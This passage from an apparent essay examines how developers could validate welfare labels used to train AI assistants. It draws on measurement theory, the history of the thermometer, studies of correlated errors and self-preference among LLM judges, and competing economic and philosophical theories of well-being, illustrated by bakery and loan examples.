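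A fourth label gives 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, so an analyst can use the spare frequencies to check how well a model with independent errors fits. If it fits badly, the analyst needs a different model of how the errors are related. Pepe and Janes cite work by Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showing that the data usually can't distinguish between such models, even though the models give very different estimates of accuracy.

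### What the criteria have in common

Even if a latent class model fits perfectly, the hidden variable may not be welfare, because it is whatever explains why the criteria agree. Suppose a developer asks three judges about the bakery: the user after reading figures on how often shops close, former bakers looking back at their savings, and a loan officer. All three may mostly be judging which option is financially safer.

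For example, suppose each judge identifies the safer option 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, and the safer option is also better for the user in 85 percent of cases. A unanimous verdict then identifies the safer option almost every time, but the better option only 85 percent of the time. The method correctly estimates that each judge is 95 percent accurate about safety, and the developer's only mistake is to call that figure the accuracy of a welfare label.

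Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem because they measure traits, such as honesty and intelligence, that nobody can observe directly. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the results. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

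A 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyze shows why both are necessary. Schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74 (1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none), but their ratings of courtesy correlated with the word-association measure of courtesy at only 0.13. The scores depended much more on the method than on the trait, probably because children who like a classmate rate them highly on everything.

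Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on a single continuum. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. So agreement between the user and a former baker is stronger evidence of validity than getting the same answer from the user twice in one afternoon. No two methods are entirely independent, so Campbell and Fiske think researchers can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning that two measures of a trait agree more than their shared method would explain.

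Developers could run similar checks by also asking each judge about something other than welfare, such as which answer is more cautious. Suppose experts' labels for which answer serves the user better correlate at 0.5 with users' hindsight labels, but at 0.8 with the experts' own caution ratings. The developer should then suspect that the experts' welfare labels mostly reflect caution.

That suspicion could be wrong, because cautious answers may serve people better in most of these cases. To decide whether 0.8 is too high, the developer needs some idea of how closely caution and welfare should go together. Campbell and Fiske acknowledge that whether something counts as trait or method depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, a tendency to give socially desirable answers can be a nuisance in one study and the subject of another.

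### How researchers validate measures of well-being

The same difficulty affects questionnaires that ask people directly how their lives are going. Researchers usually defend these by construct validation, which involves checking that the scores behave as we would expect from existing knowledge. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) examines how this works for the five-question Satisfaction with Life Scale. The scale's developers found that people tend to answer all five questions similarly, and that the scores correlate with other measures of life satisfaction. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores also correlated at 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active and keen to learn each person was.

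Alexandrova and Haybron consider this reasoning sound in principle. It treats a measure as valid to the extent that it fits with everything else we know, including theories of what well-being is. But they complain that in practice researchers rely on correlations and neglect the theories. Almost everything to do with well-being correlates with almost everything else, so very different measures can all look plausible.

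The main example compares questions about how people evaluate their lives with questions about how they feel. Life evaluations correlate more strongly with material prosperity. Feelings correlate more strongly with whether people had friends to count on, learned something new and received respect the day before. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because these respond more to income and good government. But if well-being consists of pleasant feelings, it may not depend much on income, and the stronger correlation would count against life evaluations. Statistics alone can't determine which measure is better.

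Statistical methods can also affect what goes into a measure. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, asks people how much they feel each of 20 emotions. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and removed those that added little statistically. The resulting list includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. Alexandrova and Haybron accept that PANAS may be useful, but they see little reason to expect this procedure to pick out the feelings that matter most to people.

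They propose that researchers also assess normative validity, or how well a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. At a minimum, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being gives any importance to what it measures. This would rule out very few welfare labels, since informed preference, later satisfaction and financial security all matter on some theory. But it would require a developer to explain why a criterion bears on the user's interests, which agreement between criteria cannot show.

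On a more optimistic reading of the same evidence, researchers might improve several imperfect measures and an imperfect theory together, using each to correct the others. This assumes that evidence about how people live and feel can count against a theory of what is good for them, which some philosophers deny. For those who accept the assumption, the history of the thermometer is an encouraging precedent.

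### How thermometers improved without a standard

Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, summarizes a history of temperature measurement by the philosopher Hasok Chang. Early scientists could mark a thermometer where water freezes and boils, but they had no way to check the readings in between. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture slides, when a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, one filled with alcohol reads 44°C and one filled with water reads 26°C. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, scientists already needed a thermometer they could trust.

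The problem of testing thermometers is much like the circle between mistakes and true preferences. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by asking an easier question, whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he varied a detail that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made with two kinds of glass differed by 6.5 degrees when an air thermometer read 350°C. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Regnault concluded that air thermometers were more trustworthy, although he hadn't proved them correct.

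Regnault's test is a stability test like those developers run on raters, and it has the same weakness. Several types of thermometer could each have passed it while disagreeing with one another. Scientists gained more confidence when different types agreed. The physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical device and several alcohol thermometers, and all of them gave about −40°C. Later, scientists used the theory of heat to define temperature independently of any particular substance, and experiments on gases connected that definition to actual thermometers.

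Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from standards they know to be imperfect, use them to build better ones, and then use the better ones to correct the originals. Several things that helped scientists do this for temperature are missing or much weaker for welfare, so developers have less reason to hope that they can improve welfare labels in the same way without first settling what welfare is.

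Freezing and boiling water gave scientists two fixed points, temperatures they could reproduce with some difficulty. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking air out of a flask of water, and then found that the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists had to specify the pressure and the vessel, and eventually used steam instead of the water. The loan and the identical painkillers can serve as fixed points for welfare labels, because a good criterion should get them right. But mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at the fixed points and disagree in between, and two criteria that both reject the misread loan may likewise disagree about the bakery.

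Regnault could treat disagreement as a fault in the instruments because he assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. Nobody can prove this, but it is hard to imagine temperature otherwise. The corresponding assumption about welfare, that it has a single value, is open to serious doubt. If the user's own concerns don't determine whether the bakery or the office job is better, two criteria may disagree even though both are working properly, or agree because they share a convention.

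Scientists could put several thermometers in the same bath and repeat the experiment the next day. But a user who opens the bakery can't also find out what staying would have been like, and the choice itself may change how they judge both options.

Pouillet's electrical device worked on a different principle from an alcohol thermometer, so the same fault was unlikely to affect both. But nearly all welfare criteria rely on somebody's judgment. Users, experts and former bakers may have grown up with the same ideas about money and success, which could bias their judgments in the same direction.

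Heating melts ice and expands gases whether or not anyone measures the temperature, so a theory of temperature can make predictions that turn out to be false. Living well presumably has effects too, perhaps on health or friendships. But we can treat good health as a sign that an option served someone only if we already assume that health is part of their interests or reliably accompanies them.

Agreement between methods mattered a lot in thermometry before there was a good theory. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long an object took to cool. According to NYU's slides, Chang thinks each of these was as poorly established as the clay method, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. The critics were right about Wedgwood's scale, so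 agreement can be a good guide even when nobody can justify any of the methods separately. But the methods depended on different physical processes, and welfare criteria would need to differ as much.

### When AI models supply all the labels

Welfare labels based on different criteria may differ very little if the same AI model produces all of them. A developer can ask a model to judge an answer as a fully informed user, then as the same user a year later, and then as a financial adviser. This takes little effort, and RLHS has already simulated hindsight this way. But all three labels could reflect the same misconception or the same taste in advice.

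Several recent studies have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed on about a third. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so choosing better models for a panel won't necessarily make their errors more independent.

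Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers as a panel of judges. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

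k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this level of correlation, any number of judges is worth at most 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 99.98 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

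Some of this correlation exists because some items are hard or ambiguous for everyone. But Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, and that the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. By a rough estimate, groups of people were worth about twice as many votes as the models. That comparison somewhat favors people, because a majority of people also determined the right answers.

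Using models from different companies helped less than one might expect, because in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7 percent of items, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote, because it treats judges who make the same errors as accurate.

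Kohli also ran a test closer to welfare labeling, where the models chose the better of two AI answers. The panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single model, and its nine votes were worth about two independent votes. Developers have since replaced many of the panel's models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but newer work has found a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

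Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for products sold online. The panel did better than any single judge, although its 21 votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt added less than a new family did. If one model were prompted to play an informed user, a user with hindsight and an expert, and the correlation between these roles were also 0.53, the three labels would be worth about one and a half independent votes.

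Models may also favor their own answers. This matters if the assistant that gave the advice, or a closely related model, also simulates the user's hindsight. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favor answers from their own family and from models that behave similarly. But self-preference is hard to measure, because the judge's own answers may be better.

Researchers have tried to distinguish self-preference from difficulty judging hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly capable model's wrong answer. If the rates are the same, the judge is probably struggling with a hard question, not favoring itself. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instead compares answers of equal quality, but has to use AI judges to establish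 that they are equal. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures each judge's bias by comparing its verdicts with those of three other AI models. If those models share the bias, the measurement will miss it. So even a test for bias in AI judges requires an independent standard of what makes an answer good.

A developer can use clear cases like the loan, where the right label is known, to measure how often the simulated informed user, the simulated hindsight and the simulated expert make the same mistake. If they often do, their agreement on other questions should add little confidence. If they rarely do, that is encouraging, but it mostly shows that they don't share errors of fact or arithmetic. They could still share an attitude to risk, which would hardly affect the loan labels but could determine all three bakery labels.

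Suppose the three simulated judges all tell the bakery user to stay in the job. A single cautious tendency in the underlying model could explain all three labels. If the user looks at the figures while still excited about the shop and also decides to stay, the user's label is probably better evidence than the judges' three labels together, because the user's known bias favored leaving.

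## Whether settling disagreements requires a theory of interests

The bakery user could decide to stay in the job and, on the same afternoon, say that opening the shop would make them happier. They could have every fact right and mean both answers sincerely. A developer who wants one label must then decide whether to base it on what the user would choose or on how the user expects to feel.

### When people choose what they expect to make them less happy

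Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, measured how often the option people say they would choose differs from the one they think would make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults reached by phone, and 633 students at Cornell University. The surveys drew on 13 imagined decisions. In one, a job pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while another pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

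The two answers matched 83 percent of the time on average, but the rate varied a lot with the decision. These are the rates of conflict among the students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Decision | Choice and expected happiness conflict |
|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 24% |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 25% |
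| Following an interest or a practical career | 38% |

The last decision is close to the bakery case. Of every 100 students, 62 expected to be happier following their interest, but 70 would choose the practical career. An assistant trained on the students' choices would learn to recommend the practical career to most of them, while one trained on their expected happiness would learn to recommend that most follow their interest.

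Some of the conflict may come from the survey itself. When Benjamin and colleagues put the two questions to different people, the average gap between the answers shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. But carelessness doesn't seem to explain the rest. Only 7 percent of the students said any such conflict in their answers was a mistake, though 23 percent thought they would regret it. Many explained that they were also thinking of their family's happiness or of long-term success. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of what people would choose, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all improved the prediction.

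These choices were imagined, and people may act differently when the choice is real. A follow-up study, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. The students' real rankings also differed systematically from what they expected would make them happiest.

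### The case for choice and the case for well-being reports

Bernheim would judge people's welfare by their choices, provided that they understand their options. People choosing for themselves pick an option by weighing everything that matters to them. A planner choosing on their behalf has the same task, so their choices are the right kind of judgment for the planner to use. When people report their happiness, they weigh things up to answer a question, and their answer depends on how they interpret the wording.

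In Bernheim's example, Norma is at a party and says she would be happier drinking wine than soda. She takes the soda because she has to drive home. She uses "happy" for a narrow range of feelings that leaves out getting home safely, so she isn't confused.

A broader word, such as "satisfied", might include more of what she cares about, but it wouldn't ensure she gives each part the right weight. Suppose that whenever she finished something difficult, her parents told her how satisfied she must feel. She may then call soda more satisfying because refusing wine takes willpower, but still think she would be better off with the wine.

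Bernheim also doubts that people report their feelings accurately. In pilot surveys with the economist James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but such ratings were common when people recalled the past. When the researchers asked one group how happy they would feel after a misfortune and another how happy they would *say* they were, the second group gave higher numbers.

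He still thinks well-being reports are useful for predicting choices that people can't make or have made badly. For instance, nobody gets to choose how likely an oil spill is. Researchers can use reports of happiness and life satisfaction together to predict what people would choose if they could, without deciding which is the true measure of well-being. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reviews work that uses well-being reports in such cases and sets out the assumptions on which that work depends.

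The case for well-being reports starts from the fact that a choice is partly a forecast. People may know how they feel now, but to choose well they need to know how they will feel later. Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) cites research on errors in such forecasts. For example, people may move to California expecting to be happier and turn out to be no happier. Someone who already lives with an outcome can describe it without forecasting.

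Bernheim can accept this and use the reports to work out what people would have chosen with an accurate forecast. But that choice may not be the one that would make them happiest. More than half of the students who expected to be happier following their interest would have chosen the practical career anyway. A better forecast might change some of their minds, but those who knowingly gave up happiness for something else would have no reason to change.

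Bernheim's argument also depends on people choosing in order to benefit themselves. If Norma takes the soda for her own safety, her choice is a better guide to her interests than her remark about happiness. If she takes it only to protect other drivers, the wine may have been better for her, and her choice shows what she thinks she ought to do. The same doubt applies to a student who picks the practical career for the family's sake. The family's happiness may be part of what makes the student's own life go well, or the student may be making a sacrifice.

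Choice has the advantage of letting people apply their own idea of a good life, whereas a survey question depends on how somebody worded it. But anyone who thinks a good life is one that feels good will see no reason to put Norma's choice ahead of an accurate report of how she feels.

### Why combining criteria doesn't avoid the problem

A developer who doesn't want to decide between choice and happiness could combine them, perhaps along with expert opinion and hindsight. But there is an argument that this only moves the decision somewhere else:

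1. Someone has to select the criteria to combine.
2. Someone has to decide how much each criterion counts when they conflict.
3. Someone has to decide what to do when the result is a tie.
4. Each of these decisions assumes something about what is good for people.
5. So a combination of criteria can't show which label is better unless the developer makes such an assumption.

**Selecting the criteria** does require an assumption, but sometimes a very weak one. A developer who leaves out astrologers' verdicts only has to assume that star signs have no bearing on how well a life goes. Leaving out social status takes a stronger assumption, since some people would count it as part of a good life and others as a distraction from it. Clear cases like the misread loan don't remove the need for such judgments, because choice and expected happiness would both give the right answer about the loan.

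**Weighting the criteria** looks like something that data could settle. Benjamin and colleagues estimated how strongly each aspect of life predicted the students' choices. For the career decision, the weight was 0.27 for a student's own happiness and 0.21 for their family's. Suppose a student rates the interest two points better for their own happiness and the practical career three points better for their family's. Other things being equal, the net effect on the choice is

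0.27 × 2 − 0.21 × 3 = −0.09

which leans very slightly towards the practical career. Averaged over all ten decisions that the students faced, the weights were 0.46 and 0.08, which would give

0.46 × 2 − 0.08 × 3 = 0.68

and a clear lean towards the interest.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that weights like these could help build an index of well-being, if hypothetical choices reveal the preferences that matter for welfare. The suggestion depends on that condition because the estimated weights are the ones that best predict choice. An index built from them therefore treats choice as the standard and happiness as evidence of what people would choose. If the developer instead weights every criterion equally, the result depends on how many versions of each criterion there are, as it does when each frame gets a vote.

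The argument that settling disagreements requires a theory of interests is weakest for breaking ties. A developer can toss a coin, keep the raw label or drop the pair from the training data without any view of what is good for people. But none of these gives anyone a reason to believe that the resulting label is closer to the user's interests, so the developer would still need such a view to certify the label.

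The argument also doesn't show that settling every disagreement requires a theory of interests. If every criterion that anyone takes seriously favors the same answer, the answer doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted. When the criteria conflict, the developer needs some assumption about interests, but it may be much less than a complete theory.

### Relying on common sense

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that economists can do without a philosophical theory of well-being. They think preferences can be good evidence of what serves people, just as smoke is good evidence of fire to someone with no theory of combustion. They don't think that getting what they prefer is enough to make people's lives go well, since people have false beliefs and sometimes care about things other than their own interests. They count preferences as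 good evidence only when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

The developer can check the first condition, at least roughly, by asking users whose interests they had in mind. The second is harder to check, because the developer can't tell whether someone is a good judge of their interests without some idea of what those interests are. *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* (Hersch, 2015) makes the related point that policy-makers who want to stay neutral between theories of well-being need some other way to link preferences to well-being.

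According to Fumagalli, Hausman answers that common sense provides enough of a link. On his view, we know that good health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to a good life, and philosophers don't have to agree on why before we can rely on that knowledge. Hausman returns to the theme in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (2022), a reply to Sugden.

This is right about many cases. People can see that drinking is ruining a friend's life without knowing whether it does so by causing pain, frustrating the friend's wishes or destroying friendships that are good in themselves. Common sense is also enough to correct the loan label.

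But Fumagalli objects that such general claims don't help when theories of well-being disagree, and notes that Hausman himself accepts that the conditions often aren't met. In the bakery case, common sense suggests that happiness, security, health and achievement are all good for the user, but not how much security is worth giving up for how much achievement, which is what the user has to decide. A good record in simpler decisions doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who always finds the cheapest phone contract may still be a poor judge of careers.

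### Deferring to values or to informed preferences

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius think a policy meant to improve people's lives should promote what people value, meaning what they see as important to their own well-being, rather than what they prefer. Such a policy should promote pleasure for those who think a good life is a pleasant one, and excellence for those who think it is an excellent one.

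This helps when a passing preference conflicts with something the person has cared about for years. Suppose the bakery user has always put their children's security first and is briefly excited by an empty shop with a nice window. Their values then give the developer a reason to discount the excitement. But if the user has cared just as long about working for themselves, their values support both answers, and the developer has to find out how much each value matters. The user may weigh the two differently from one week to the next, as they did with their preferences.

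Haybron and Tiberius base their proposal on respect. They think policy-makers shouldn't impose a view of well-being on people who don't share it. That could be a good reason to train an assistant on labels that fit users' values, even if some users are wrong about what is good for them. But a developer needs a different kind of reason to certify those labels as bias-corrected, because respecting someone's judgment doesn't require believing that it is correct.

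Fumagalli defends the theory that satisfying a person's informed preferences is itself what makes their life go better. A developer who accepts this theory can conclude that if Norma understands the consequences and prefers soda, then soda is better for her, however much happier the wine would have made her.

Fumagalli argues that informed and consistent preferences are worth trusting because people who satisfy them tend to do better. Suppose a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to switch to an option they prefer. Starting with C, the user pays to switch to B, then to A, then back to C, and ends up $3 poorer. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise choices like these once they saw the inconsistency.

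The lost $3 shows that something is wrong with the three preferences together but, as with Savage's lottery choices, consistency doesn't determine which one to change. The claim that informed people do better also needs a measure of doing better. Money is a good enough measure in the $3 case, because the user ends up with the same option and less cash. We have no such measure for comparing the bakery with the office job.

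Fumagalli accepts that working out someone's informed preferences usually involves assumptions about what welfare is, and regards this as a feature of the concept of welfare that affects every theory. That is a fair defense of the informed-preference theory against its rivals. But relying on these assumptions also means that a label based on informed preferences is certified only for people who accept them.

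### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on a theory

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein aimed to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's 2020 article turns this into a presumption that regulators should treat people as the best judges of their own well-being, as long as those people are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias.

Sunstein hopes for what he calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a rule while disagreeing about the theory behind it. He finds fault with all the main theories of well-being. Theories based on pleasure leave out much of what people care about. His example is Mary, a professional tennis player who doesn't enjoy tennis much but wants to see how good she can get. Theories based on preferences give too little weight to bias and to the ingredients of a life that almost anyone would call good. Theories that list objective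 goods tend to understate how much people differ. The presumption is a practical way to allow for these faults, and regulators may set it aside if someone's choices lead to a life that is bad on any reasonable account, for example because it is painful, brutal or short.

To apply the presumption, Sunstein suggests looking at what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and when they consider all the relevant features of their options. This advice is sensible and would lead nearly everyone to correct the loan label.

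People can agree on the presumption because they understand "bias" differently. Sunstein counts present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what is immediate, as an error to remove. Bernheim sees no justification for this except in special cases such as addiction. One could just as well say that true happiness comes from living in the moment and that people overthink decisions about the future. Bernheim wonders whether economists who treat the long-run view as correct are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them. He and Sunstein could both accept the presumption and still disagree about which of a user's labels to correct.

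Sunstein also objects to Bernheim's distinction between ends and means. Under that distinction, Norma's preference for apples over pears is a judgment about ends. But she presumably wants an apple because she expects it to taste better, and she wants a tasty snack as part of a pleasant afternoon, and so on up to a good life. If a good life is the only real end, nearly every judgment is about means, and people can be wrong about nearly all of them.

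The bakery is then also a means, and the user could be wrong to want it even if they knew every fact about bakeries. Bernheim's definition excludes this kind of mistake. But to show that the user had made it, a developer would need an account of a good life that the user's choice falls short of. Sunstein accepts that such accounts exist and might be right, but advises regulators to be very cautious about using them.

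### Giving up welfare as the standard

In *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden proposes that economists stop trying to measure how well off people are and judge policies by the opportunities they give people. In his view, more opportunity is better because it lets people get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants change. Economists then don't need to reconstruct anyone's true preferences, so the dispute about the inner rational agent no longer matters.

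This suits the bakery user rather well. An assistant could explain how to open a shop, test the idea at weekends or ask for unpaid leave, and then let the user decide. Telling the user about a third option may help them more than ranking the first two.

Sugden's standard is less helpful with the loan. The user could have put off the repair whether or not they misread the interest rate, so simply counting their options would not reveal the problem. The standard would also have to require that users be able to see what their options cost. That would be a natural addition, but the developer would then have to decide which facts users must be able to see, and how clearly.

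An assistant also can't give every option equal emphasis, because it has to put something first and leave something out. Developers train it to make these choices by ranking its answers. They could rank the answers by how many worthwhile options each one opens up, but judging which options are worthwhile still requires a view about interests. Sugden's proposal is a serious alternative to asking which label serves the user better, but it doesn't answer that question.

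### Accepting only what every theory accepts

Perhaps a developer can stay neutral by accepting a label only if the option it favors leaves the user better off according to every major theory of well-being. Fumagalli describes the usual division of these theories into those based on mental states such as pleasure, those based on preferences, and those that list goods such as health, education and friendship.

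The corrected loan label passes easily. If waiting for the repair does no harm, saving $2,680 leaves the user more to spend on pleasure, on whatever they prefer, and on the goods on any objective list.

For the bakery, the theories may well disagree. A theory based on pleasure might favor the office job because running the shop means early mornings and worry. A theory based on informed preferences might favor the shop, if the user still wants it after hearing about the mornings. A list theory might include both achievement and financial security, and favor the shop or the job depending on how much weight each gets. If the theories disagree, the developer can't rank the two answers. The rule works like P*, with theories in place of frames, so adding a theory can only remove rankings.

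The students' answers give a rough idea of the cost. Take their choices to stand for a theory based on preferences, and their expected happiness to stand for one based on mental states. If the developer keeps only the labels on which both agree, 95 percent survive for the apple and the orange but only 62 percent for the career decision. The surviving career labels also give a different picture from either theory:

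| Labels used for the career decision | Share favoring the practical career |
|---|---|
| Choice | 70% |
| Expected happiness | 38% |
| Only those on which both agree | 56% |

The 56 percent is the result among students who didn't face a conflict. It doesn't show what would serve the others, and it isn't a compromise between two views of what is good for the students.

Someone also has to decide which theories count as major. Leaving out theories based on mental states will produce more complete rankings, and so will leaving out theories based on preferences, but the two sets of rankings will often conflict. Versions of the same theory also disagree. Objective-list theories, for example, can differ on how much friendship matters relative to health. If a developer requires every version of every theory to agree, even fewer labels will pass.

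The developer could instead give each theory a weight, as Naik and Reck do with frames. That would produce more rankings, but it requires a common scale for comparing, say, a gain in pleasure with a gain in achievement. Unanimity is a more defensible certification rule, because anyone who holds one of the included theories can accept every label that passes. However, it leaves out most of the labels that people argue about.

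### Letting users choose which of their judgments counts

A developer could also let the user decide whether the assistant should go by what they want today, what they want on calmer days, or what they expect to be glad of in ten years. The advantage is that the decision doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of a good life.

People do seem to distinguish between what they would choose and what they think should govern their choice. Benjamin and colleagues asked many of their respondents both what they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose, and the two answers differed 28 percent of the time. So the second question is meaningful, and someone who says "I'd buy the shop, but I'd want myself to wait" has told the developer something useful.

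But users have to answer in some frame or other, and the answer may depend on it. Suppose the developer asks the bakery user twice, once during an exciting week and once during a calm one, which week's judgment should count. There are four possible results:

| Answer in the exciting week | Answer in the calm week | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the calm week | Trust the calm week | The user endorses the calm judgment from both points of view |
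| Trust the exciting week | Trust the exciting week | The user endorses the excited judgment from both points of view |
| Trust the exciting week | Trust the calm week | Each time, the user trusts how they feel at the moment |
| Trust the calm week | Trust the exciting week | Each time, the user distrusts how they feel at the moment |

When the two answers agree, the developer has good evidence, especially if the user says while excited that they shouldn't be trusted. When the answers differ, the developer faces the original conflict again, now over which answer should count. Asking the user to settle it would take a third question, which the user would also have to answer in some frame. Joe had the same difficulty at the mirror and the cafeteria counter.

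Asking in advance doesn't avoid this problem. Bernheim considers a version of Norma who says she wishes she could stop drinking so much and would commit to soda before the party if she could. A developer who enforces that commitment lets her earlier preference override her later one. That may well be right, and it is often what people who make such commitments want, but committing earlier doesn't show that she knew better then.

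Even two matching answers show only what the user endorses. Someone who puts duty first in every mood may consistently ask the assistant to follow a judgment that is bad for them. Sunstein distinguishes the claim that people know what is good for them from the claim that their lives are theirs to run. The second claim strongly supports letting the user choose, whatever the frame. If the bakery user asks the assistant to hold them to their cautious plan, the developer has a good reason to comply, even without certifying that the plan is better for them.

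### How much theory each correction needs

Settling a disagreement about a misread price requires very little theory of interests. The developer has to assume that paying more for the same thing is worse for the user, or that a user who wanted a loan costing $200 isn't served by one costing $2,680. Every major theory supports this in ordinary circumstances, and the user agrees on hearing the figure. Anyone who rejected it would have to explain what the user gains by paying the extra interest.

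**Present and later satisfaction** need a rule for adding up a life over time. Researchers can ask people at intervals how they feel, but Bernheim points out that even perfect answers wouldn't show how much each moment should count. Suppose the user would rate their satisfaction as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10 that means the same thing every year:

| Option | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
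| Bakery | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Office job | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let δ be the weight of each year relative to the one before. The bakery is better if

4 + 6δ + 9δ² > 6 + 6δ + 6δ²

which simplifies to 3δ² > 2, so δ has to be more than about 0.82. If a year's satisfaction counts equally whenever it comes, δ is 1 and the bakery wins by a point. If each year counts for only 70 percent as much as the one before, the job wins.

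The developer doesn't need a complete theory of interests for this, or even an exact value of δ. Someone who thinks δ should be 0.9 and someone who thinks it should be 1 can both accept the label that favors the bakery. But both are assuming that satisfaction is what matters and that a good third year can make up for a bad first one. Someone who thinks an improving life is better than a level one with the same total satisfaction would need a different formula.

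**A change of values** needs the most theory, and some theories don't cover it. Sunstein's example is a keen meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat, partly from learning something and partly from a change in preferences. The developer can treat what the person learned like a misread price, by giving other meat-eaters the same information before they choose. The developer can't handle the change in preferences this way, because neither the meat-eater nor the salad-lover has a fact wrong.

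The bakery user who says security matters more to them than it used to is in the same position. A theory that defines people's good as whatever they prefer when informed implies one verdict for the earlier preferences and another for the later ones, so it needs a further rule about which set counts. The developer could, for example, give more weight to preferences that last longer, but how long each preference lasts may itself depend on whether the shop failed.

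The developer can use a theory based on pleasure to compare the two lives without deciding which values are right, because only how each life feels counts in that theory. A list of goods also allows a comparison if it specifies how much security a given amount of achievement is worth. The developer could use either theory to rank the bakery against the office job, given a good enough forecast of both. But the user might fully understand the theory and still reject the ranking because they care about something it leaves out.
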